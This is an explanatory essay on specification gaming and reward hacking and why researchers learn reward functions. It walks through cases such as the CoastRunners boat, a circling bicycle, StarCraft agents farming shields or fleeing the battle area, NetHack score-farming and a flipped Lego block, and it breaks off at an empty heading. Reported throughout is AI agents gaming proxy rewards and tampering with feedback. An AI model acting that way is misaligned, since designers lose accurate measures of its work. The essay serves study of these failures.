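# Specification Gaming and Reward Hacking as Reasons to Learn Reward Functions Instead of Writing Them

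## Reward functions and the argument for learning them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it acts more often in ways that earn high scores. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play chess and Go better than any person, to control robots, and to improve the answers of chat assistants. People can write the reward function by hand, as a formula or a program, but written reward functions have often given high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted. The alternative is to learn the reward function from what people do, which of two results they prefer, or what they approve of. The failures of written reward functions have been one of the main arguments for learning them, although whether learning removes a failure or moves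 it somewhere else is a separate question.

A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The robot is the *agent*, the system in training. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as turning left when its camera shows crumbs on the left. The *reward* is the number it receives at each step; suppose that it gets one point for every second in which the camera shows no dirt, and nothing otherwise. The *return* is what these rewards add up to over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

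r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + β³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and the discount factor β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about a third of a point now. Anything in the flat that does not affect this sum has no influence on what the robot learns.

For some tasks the right reward is obvious. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. What the owner of the flat wants is harder to write down. It includes a clean floor, but also an unharmed cat, unscratched chair legs and a lost earring left where somebody can find it. The *true reward* is a reward function that captures everything the person wants, and in most real tasks nobody can compute it. The *proxy reward* is the one that training uses, here a point for each second without visible dirt. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement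 Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws much the same distinction between "intended" and "observed" rewards. A mismatch between the true reward and the proxy is a *misspecification*. For example, a robot parked with its camera against a white wall sees no dirt, so it collects a point every second without cleaning the floor.

### Gaming, hacking and two neighbouring faults

The parked robot is a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework instead of learning the material. By 2020 they had collected about 60 cases from AI research, including a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing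 the course. Such behaviour is good news if the only question is whether the learning algorithm works, since the agent did find a way to score. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which astonished Go experts, was also an unexpected way to get a high reward. Krakovna and colleagues place specification gaming and inventive solutions like Move 37 on one spectrum and know of no objective way to tell them apart. The difference depends on what the designer wanted, which the reward function captures only in part.

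*Reward hacking* is a slightly older term. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes it as an easy solution that formally maximises the written objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, an office cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes might make new ones.

Papers differ in how they use "reward hacking" and related terms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, uses "reward gaming" to mean an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward specification. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses "reward hacking" as the general term and divides it into gaming and tampering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses "reward gaming" in its title and "reward hacking" in its text. When both the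 proxy reward and the true reward can be measured, it is useful to define reward hacking more narrowly, as specification gaming in which the proxy reward is high or rising while the true reward is low or falling.

Two other faults are easy to confuse with these. In *reward tampering*, the agent changes the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it, whereas a gaming agent leaves that process alone and exploits the behaviour it already rewards. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal that produced just as much reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which the agent receives reward if and only if it collects a coin. The agent learns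 to go to the end of the level, which coincides with collecting the coin in training but not afterwards. The fault is not in the reward function, so improving that function would not count as fixing it.

### The argument for learning the reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Their two motives, as quoted by Rawat and Rust, were to model how humans and animals learn and to build an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain", rather than to correct misbehaving agents. They sought to recover the reward instead of just copying the expert's actions because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In that essay's driving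 example, an engineer who wrote the reward would need an exhaustive list of good and bad behaviours with a weight for each, down to how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Inverse reinforcement learning instead fits the weights to records of human driving.

In the 2010s, gaming became a reason in its own right to learn reward functions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked how anyone would write a reward for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. They warned that a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that "optimizes our reward function without actually satisfying our preferences". A year later, Leike and colleagues traced the difficulty to the user, who "only has an implicit understanding of the task objective".

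1. Designers cannot measure what they want directly, so the rewards they write are measurable stand-ins for it.
2. Designers cannot foresee every way of scoring well on a stand-in.
3. Stronger optimisers find more of these ways.
4. People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify.
5. Designers should therefore infer the reward from people instead of writing it.

Much of the support for the claims about stand-ins and foresight comes from the six causes of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues list. An agent sees only part of the world (*partially observed goals*), so a designer who wants a clean office can only reward an office that looks clean to the robot. In principle, some function of the robot's observations and actions always matches the true objective, but it is often far too complicated to use. Many goals also involve concepts that a neural network has to learn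 (*abstract rewards*), and carefully chosen inputs can fool such networks. A third cause is *Goodhart's law*, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. A cleaning robot's success may normally rise with the amount of bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

The remaining causes have more to do with what designers overlook. In *complicated systems*, an exploitable flaw becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex, just as longer programs tend to have more bugs. *Feedback loops* can override the original purpose. For example, a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them even more popular, until clicks no longer indicate which advertisements are useful. *Environmental embedding* means that the reward has to exist somewhere physical,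 such as a sensor or a set of transistors, where a capable agent could in principle interfere with it.

Amodei and colleagues think it more fruitful to look for general causes of these failures than to treat each one as a designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing a better objective, because the same causes turn up in unrelated tasks. They concede that in fairly simple systems the problem may not arise, or developers can correct it without much harm. The worry about written rewards was therefore mainly about harder tasks and more capable agents, which is why the claim about stronger optimisers matters so much. Krakovna and colleagues argue that even a slight misspecification may let a very good algorithm find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer algorithm would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer meant. They present this as a possibility, not a measured result.

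The claim about recognition specifically favours learning. A person can convey a task by writing it down, demonstrating it or judging somebody else's attempt, and may be able to do one of these but not another. The owner of the vacuum cleaner could not write a formula for a well-kept flat and would probably steer the robot badly, but can quickly say which of two floors looks better. Christiano and colleagues point out that demonstration fails when a robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Their method requires people only to recognise what they want. People compare pairs of short video clips, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses "reward learning" for the whole family of methods, which includes inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human feedback,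 where the data are comparisons.

A learned reward function, like a written one, is a measurable stand-in for the true reward. Nobody can foresee every way of scoring well on it, and a stronger optimiser will presumably find more of them. But learning can capture judgements that nobody managed to put into a formula, and designers can collect more of these judgements once the agent has found a loophole. The argument for learning rewards therefore depends on whether the learned stand-in is closer to the true reward and easier to correct than the written one, which may well differ from task to task.

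There is good evidence that people's choices carry usable information about their preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that used 110 million trips to infer travellers' route preferences, including how they weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The fitted reward function has 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. However, a route planner has few opportunities to exploit flaws in its reward function, so this result is probably better evidence of the data's value than of how a learned reward holds up against a strong optimiser.

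### Reward modelling as a research programme

Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, developed the argument into a research programme called *reward modelling*. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, while an agent learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. Both learn at the same time, so the user sees what the agent is currently doing. Separating the two means that the user does not have to comment on every action of an agent that may train for weeks, or work out which actions led to a good result. It also lets developers examine the reward model on its own, apart from the agent's policy, and switch to a more capable agent when one becomes available.

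The programme assumes that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy" and that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". To support the second assumption, Leike and colleagues cite computer science problems such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, where a solution may take very long to find but almost no time to check. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as producing it unless the answer comes with an explanation.

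People cannot judge some outcomes without help, such as machine code, a folded protein, or the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem, which take years to appear. For these, the paper proposes *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents that have already learned easier tasks help people judge harder ones. For instance, someone assessing a machine-written fantasy novel could have assistants summarise the plot and report on how the characters develop. The paper leaves open whether the assistants' small mistakes grow into larger ones along the chain.

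Leike and colleagues aimed to solve every problem in which the agent's incentives depart from the user's intentions. Their paper gives a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. If there are any sequences of actions and observations in which the agent behaves acceptably, a function that rewards only those sequences is suitable. The proof doesn't show how to find this function, and the paper goes on to discuss whether a reward model could represent it, learn it from a feasible amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases. Leike and colleagues include reward hacking in their list of challenges. They write that developers can in principle remove gaming by improving the reward model, but that whether this works in practice is "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

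### Where a learned reward can still go wrong

A learned reward can be wrong because the human data are flawed, because the model fits them poorly, or because it is applied to situations the data do not cover. Human feedback depends on what people notice. For example, an owner who only glances at the living room will approve of a robot that has pushed the crumbs under the rug, and the reward model will correctly learn that this earns approval. Demonstrations can also mislead, because human experts rarely behave optimally, and a method that assumes they do will treat their mistakes as preferences.

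Even perfect data don't determine a unique reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats as the key issue that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. The set always includes a function that is zero everywhere, since it makes all policies equally good. Choosing one function therefore requires a criterion beyond the data, and the choice may be poor. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned reward function with very many inputs may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension", since an agent that maximises reward has every incentive to seek out those values.

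Two reward functions can fit the observed behaviour equally well but recommend different behaviour in a new environment. Rawat and Rust give the mathematics. A second reward function can be built from any reward function r and any rule h that assigns a number to each situation. At every step, it equals r plus the discounted value that h is expected to have in the next situation, minus the value of h in the present one. It leads to exactly the same behaviour as r in the original environment, so no amount of watching the agent there will tell the two apart. But the expected value of h depends on what actions lead to in that environment. If actions have different consequences in a new environment, the two functions can recommend different behaviour there, and at most one of them is what the person wanted.

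Training itself causes this kind of change, because an improving agent reaches situations that nobody had seen when they gave their feedback. When people supplied comparisons only at the start of training, Christiano and colleagues found that the fitted reward "captures only part of the true reward" and that an agent maximising it could behave bizarrely. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. A year earlier, Amodei and colleagues had listed the opposite policy among ten possible defences against reward hacking. Designers would learn a reward function in advance and then freeze it so that the agent could not influence it, but Amodei and colleagues note that this gives up the chance to improve it later. Continued feedback keeps that chance but gives the agent a way to influence its own reward through the people who supply the feedback, which Everitt and colleagues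 discuss as feedback tampering.

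## A racing boat and a bicycle that went in circles for points

The racing boat in the collection by Krakovna and colleagues comes from the video game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company trained an agent to maximise this score.

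The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course normally. A person can see that this was bad racing without having a formula for the true reward.

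### Who wrote the reward

OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score as the reward instead of writing a formula for good racing. They assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Using a game's score in this way was normal practice. The boat experiment ran on a platform that OpenAI had released earlier that month, which let agents play games and use websites by looking at the screen and pressing keys. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that the first release had 1,000 Flash browser games, 100 of them with reward functions. For these, a neural network read the score off the screen and passed it to the agent as its reward.

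Krakovna and colleagues instead call the points for targets a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. On this description, finishing the race was the task and the targets were a badly chosen extra. But OpenAI's post mentions no separate reward for finishing, so the points seem to have been the whole reward. The difference affects which repairs could work. A theorem from 1999 shows how to add shaping rewards safely, but it applies only when the original reward is already right.

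The case is therefore weak evidence that a good reward for racing is hard to write. A designer writing one might have rewarded only finishing, or net progress along the course, and the boat would have gained nothing by circling in the lagoon. The case is better evidence that people can fail to foresee what a sensible-looking score will encourage. The score presumably worked for human players because they already wanted to win the race, so it did not have to give them that goal. A measure designed for people may depend on motives that an agent doesn't have.

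The fault is also hard to see from the reward function alone. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, point out that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the path, unless the items reappear. They think the boat would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. A designer would have to check the reward against everything the environment allows, which is much more work than checking that the formula makes sense.

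*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a version of the problem small enough to work out by hand. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and four of the squares have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent gains 3 points for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow and loses 1 point for every step. A clockwise lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow squares, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off the same arrow square for eight steps enters it four times and also earns 4 points, so the reward function does not favour sailing around the track.

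The environment also records net clockwise progress, which is hidden from the agent and stays at zero for a boat that steps back and forth. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent trained only on the points finds the exploit by itself. The researchers needed boats that did not use the exploit for their experiments, so they trained them on net progress instead. This fix was easy, but it was possible only because a program can compute the true reward in this small environment.

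### The remedies that OpenAI proposed

Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI suggested three directions for research. An agent could learn to complete the course from human demonstrations, since the vast majority of people would try to complete it. People could also evaluate the agent's attempts or share control with it. Clark and Amodei thought "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have stopped the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function for a new one, which would probably prioritize finishing, the usual goal of racing games.

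The post doesn't report testing any of these on CoastRunners. The suggestion about feedback is plausible, since a burning boat going the wrong way is very easy to recognise as bad driving. But the example is little evidence that feedback would help in tasks where bad behaviour looks good.

Clark and Amodei acknowledged that the methods might have their own shortcomings, and gave two examples of how inferring a reward from other games could fail. An agent might learn from many racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, and wrongly treat it as minor in a new setting where the stakes are higher. A neural network used to infer the reward may also assign high rewards that correspond to no reasonable goal, a weakness that Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out in learned reward functions.

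### Why circling can be worth more than finishing

An invented example shows how the arithmetic can favour the lagoon. Suppose that a loop pays 30 points at the start of every 20 steps, for as long as the boat keeps circling. Finishing the race takes 50 steps, pays a bonus of 100 points and ends the game. No other points are available, and the discount factor is 0.99, so that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. Circling forever is then worth

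30 + 30 × 0.99²⁰ + 30 × 0.99⁴⁰ + … = 30 / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 165

and finishing is worth

100 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61.

An agent that maximises this reward should circle. It would gain nothing by circling for a while and then finishing, because any such plan is worth between 61 and 165. Finishing is the better choice only if the bonus multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰ is more than the value of the loop, so the bonus must be more than about 272 points.

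A designer who noticed the problem might set the bonus at 300, which works until something else changes. If the targets reappear after 10 steps instead of 20, the bonus has to exceed about 519. If they still take 20 steps but the discount factor rises to 0.999, which gives distant rewards more weight, the threshold is about 1,592. Neither change affects how much the designer wants the boat to finish. Choosing the right bonus requires knowing about the loop, and a designer who knows about it could stop rewarding it instead.

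### A bicycle that was paid for approaching its goal

The same kind of failure had appeared 18 years earlier, in a reward that researchers wrote themselves. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to learn two skills at once: balancing on a bicycle and riding it to a particular place. A beginner that keeps falling over will hardly ever reach a distant goal by accident, so a reward for arriving would give it almost nothing to learn from, which is the usual reason for shaping.

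In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It gained reward for roughly half of each lap, while approaching the goal, and lost none while moving away. The researchers recognised that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour. They eventually got the agent to balance and reach the goal.

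The bicycle is a clearer example than CoastRunners of why rewards are hard to design by hand. The researchers had the right goal and wrote the extra reward specifically for this task, but they left out a penalty for moving away. This is an easy mistake to make because "reward it for getting closer" sounds complete.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes the passage about the circles and illustrates the problem with a numerical example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move along the row loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. The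 bicycle can repeat this without limit, so it earns more the longer it delays reaching the goal.

Subtracting 3 points for every move in the wrong direction removes the gain from going back and forth. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as before the designer added anything.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

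Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of repair into a general rule, a year before Ng and Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can express how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

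F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which appeared as β in the previous section. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so each move forward adds 3 points and each move back subtracts 3.

To see why this is safe, take an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards that it collects, discounted in the usual way, add up to

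[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term in the middle of the path. After T steps, all that remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. Over an endless path, therefore,

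shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy. The best policy therefore stays the best, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. The argument also applies at every later state, where shaping lowers the value of each available action by the same Φ(s) without changing their ranking. If the task has an end and γ is less than 1, the designer has to give the final states a potential of zero. Otherwise the return includes an extra term that depends on when and where the agent stops.

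Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward function other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling the whole function may make a worse policy optimal. Other bonuses can be harmless, but the designer has to show this separately for each environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that were not based on a potential.

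The formula is almost the same as the one that makes inverse reinforcement learning ambiguous, with Φ in place of the rule h. Adding such a term does not change how the best agent behaves. This protects a designer who adds one, but it also means that an observer cannot tell whether one is there. The designer's term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, whereas the terms built from h depend on an expectation, so the designer's guarantee still holds if the consequences of actions change.

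### What potentials can and cannot do

The theorem allows any potential, but the ideal choice for Φ(s) is the highest return an agent can expect from state s. With this potential, the agent would only have to look one step ahead to find the best action. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of them.

Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where every step costs 1 point and a move succeeds 80% of the time; otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. As Klassen describes it, their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose by a fixed amount with each one. The state recorded which flags had been collected, so the agent could not collect the same flag twice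 for extra reward. Targets in a boat race could work the same way.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so the agent may still be slow to find it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how well the shaping guides exploration depends on the agent's initial estimates of its actions' value and on the task's own rewards. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, reports of faster learning with potentials have mostly come from gridworlds and other small systems, and most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have used simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

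The larger limitation is that shaping covered by the theorem also preserves the original reward's mistakes. In the invented boat race, suppose the designer adds shaping rewards and gives the starting position a potential of 40. The value of circling falls from 165 to 125 and that of finishing from 61 to 21, so circling is still ahead by 104 points, as it would be with any other choice of potential.

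Potential-based shaping can stop a designer's hints from corrupting a good objective, but it doesn't help the designer find one. It would have helped with CoastRunners only if someone had first replaced the score with a reward for finishing, and then used the targets as hints about how to get there. Writing down the original reward is easy enough for a boat race but difficult for a robot that scrambles eggs, and learning from people is meant to address that difficulty.

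### Enemies with shields, and a dungeon that agents did not explore

Twenty years after the theorem, the bicycle's problem turned up again in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark made of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit in an army, and the overall aim is to win as many battles as possible. The default reward gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning. But one of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, recalls in an account for Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to eliminate Protoss units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

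Like the bicycle's reward, this one rewarded progress but included no penalty when that progress was undone. A potential based on the enemy's remaining strength would have closed the loophole, because the agents would have lost about as much reward when a shield point grew back as they had gained by removing it.

The benchmark also offers a reward without shaping, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This removes the incentive to farm shields, but Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, says that in early experiments without shaping, the agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and was fairly good at winning battles. Because the rewards were going up, the team thought the agents were learning to fight. The designers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary and kept the reward the same.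 Even an objective as simple as winning can leave out something the designer takes for granted, in this case that the agents should do the fighting themselves.

The dungeon game NetHack is another frequently told example, although it is less clear that learning was responsible. To win, a player has to descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and then "ascend" to become a demigod. This happens far too rarely for an agent to learn from it, so researchers have commonly used the game's score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and depth reached. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) pointed out that experts can win while keeping their score low, and thought that maximising the score was "likely insufficient for solving the game". They still recommended the score as a sensible measure of gradual progress, because they considered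 winning out of reach for the foreseeable future.

The following year, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents "learned" to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there instead of making progress towards the goal. In the organisers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) explain that the game assigned characters in rotation, some of them very weak, and that the median gave teams a strong reason to improve their results with the weak ones. Staying near the top of the dungeon protected these characters from dangerous monsters. It probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since an agent that does not explore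 can easily run out of food.

Hambro and colleagues call this restriction intentional, and write that many teams "indulged in strategies that optimised in-game score" instead of going deeper. The top three programs were written by hand and used no neural network. Even the best entry in the neural category, which seems to have kept to the first level, used its trained network only for fighting and followed hand-written rules for everything else, including exploration. The NetHack results therefore came at least partly from people exploiting the competition's rules. They are a good example of Goodhart's law, but weaker evidence than the boat or the StarCraft battles of what a learning agent will find on its own.

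The winning program's median score was 5,300, while a player who ascends scores at least 12,200 and about 7 million on average. For future competitions, Hambro and colleagues suggested measuring particular achievements on the way to ascension, so that the ranking would better reflect progress in the game.

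## A Lego block turned upside down, and how experts write reward functions

A robot arm doesn't come with a score as a game does, so its designers have to write the reward themselves. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one within 7.5 seconds. One version they tried while designing the reward led the agent to turn the brick over instead.

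In an account by Krakovna and colleagues, the goal was to stack a red block on a blue one, and the agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. Stacking the red block raises its bottom face well above the table, but so does turning it upside down, which is much easier.

Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller specification would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

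| The reward requires that | This rules out | The agent could still |
|---|---|---|
| the red block's bottom face is high | leaving the block alone | flip the block or hold it in the air |
| and the gripper is not touching the block | holding it in the air | flip the block |
| and the top face is above the bottom face | flipping it | toss the block upwards |
| and the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block | nearly all tosses | balance the block so loosely that it soon falls off |

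Each condition is easy to write once somebody has seen or imagined the behaviour it excludes. But, as with the boat, a designer can't tell from the reward function alone what is still missing.

### Which reward produced the flip

Popov and colleagues describe the fault differently. The flip did not come from their reward for the final outcome, which was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. An arm moving at random almost never earned that reward, so the researchers added shaping rewards, as with the bicycle: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it. In the published version, the brick counts as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that the arm must then be holding it.

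The agent flipped the brick because it received a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". The reward used the brick's height as a proxy for grasping, not for stacking. The paper doesn't describe the fix, but measuring height from the centre of the brick would probably have been enough, since turning a brick over leaves its centre at about the same height.

The same list of rewards caused two other failures. In one, the agent learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The final version included a reward that rose smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its destination. With this and a similar reward for reaching towards the first brick, the agent learned the whole task.

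Popov and colleagues also trained an agent without shaping. They started each attempt at a random point in a successful run by a controller they had already trained, so the agent was often only a few movements away from success. The simple reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and the agent learned the task in about a million steps. A human demonstrator could supply the successful runs instead, so demonstrations can get around a badly shaped reward without anybody fitting a reward function to them.

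In the original Lego experiment, a program could already tell whether the bricks were stacked. The mistake was in an extra reward meant to guide the agent toward stacking them. The popular account uses the experiment to show how hard it is to specify an outcome, but it is more like the case of the bicycle that rode in circles than like tasks whose goal nobody can write down.

### What collections of anecdotes can show

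The flipped block is one entry in the list that Krakovna and colleagues compiled from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) had already gathered first-hand, fact-checked stories from people who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In a 1994 experiment, Karl Sims selected creatures for how fast their centre of mass moved horizontally, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.

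Dharna and colleagues published *AI Finds A Way* in August 2026 as a sequel to the 2018 collection. It contains 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers, 16 of them told for the first time. In some, the fault was easy to fix. For instance, Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of the game Pokémon Red, and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly different screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

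Others would have been much harder to foresee. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit that produced a steady oscillating signal, and gave some credit for any signal so that the search had somewhere to start. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio. It picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to be stable enough during the two-millisecond test.

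These collections are good evidence that the problem occurs with more than one kind of algorithm. An evolutionary method produced a gait that let a six-legged robot move quickly upside down without using its feet, and a later reinforcement learning experiment produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips. The collections also show that designers can overlook many different things, including radio waves in the room.

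Collections of these stories can't show how often written reward functions fail. Researchers contribute stories that surprised them, and few would write in about a reward function that worked as expected. Sixty failures might have come from a hundred reward functions or from a hundred thousand. Some of the 26 accounts in the newest collection aren't failures, including AlphaGo's victory and a useful discovery in quantum optics. Details can also change in the retelling, as they did with the Lego block. Dharna and colleagues don't give a failure rate, but they remark that most experienced developers expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes. This testimony is some evidence, but measuring the rate would require a sample of reward functions that weren't chosen because they failed.

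### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to write a reward function for the same small task. The participants were 18 doctoral students or postdocs, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. All had used or studied reinforcement learning, although an in-depth course on it was enough to qualify as an expert. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and those who trained the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

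The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then has to go back to the water. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

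A simple reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise encodes the task correctly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added some form of shaping, and 53% submitted a reward function that did not encode the task. Booth and colleagues identified the faulty functions by computing the best policy for each submission, so slow or unlucky training can't explain the result. Most of the faulty functions worked in some layouts. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners.

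One participant's reasoning shows how the mistake comes about. The participant gave 1 to an agent that was neither hungry nor thirsty, the best condition, and −1 to one that was both, the worst. The participant considered thirst worse than hunger, so gave 0.3 to an agent that was only hungry and −0.35 to one that was only thirsty. This ranking is reasonable, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this earns 0.3 on most steps. One that goes to eat can earn 1 per step for a while, but it soon becomes thirsty and then loses a point on nearly every step of the walk back. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the study's smaller grid, the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before becoming thirsty again.

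Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each condition was in itself. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, even though the agent maximises that total. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. They also cite earlier research in which non-experts made a similar mistake when training agents with feedback. A method that learns a reward from human ratings may therefore inherit the error if it treats each rating as a reward to add up.

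### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

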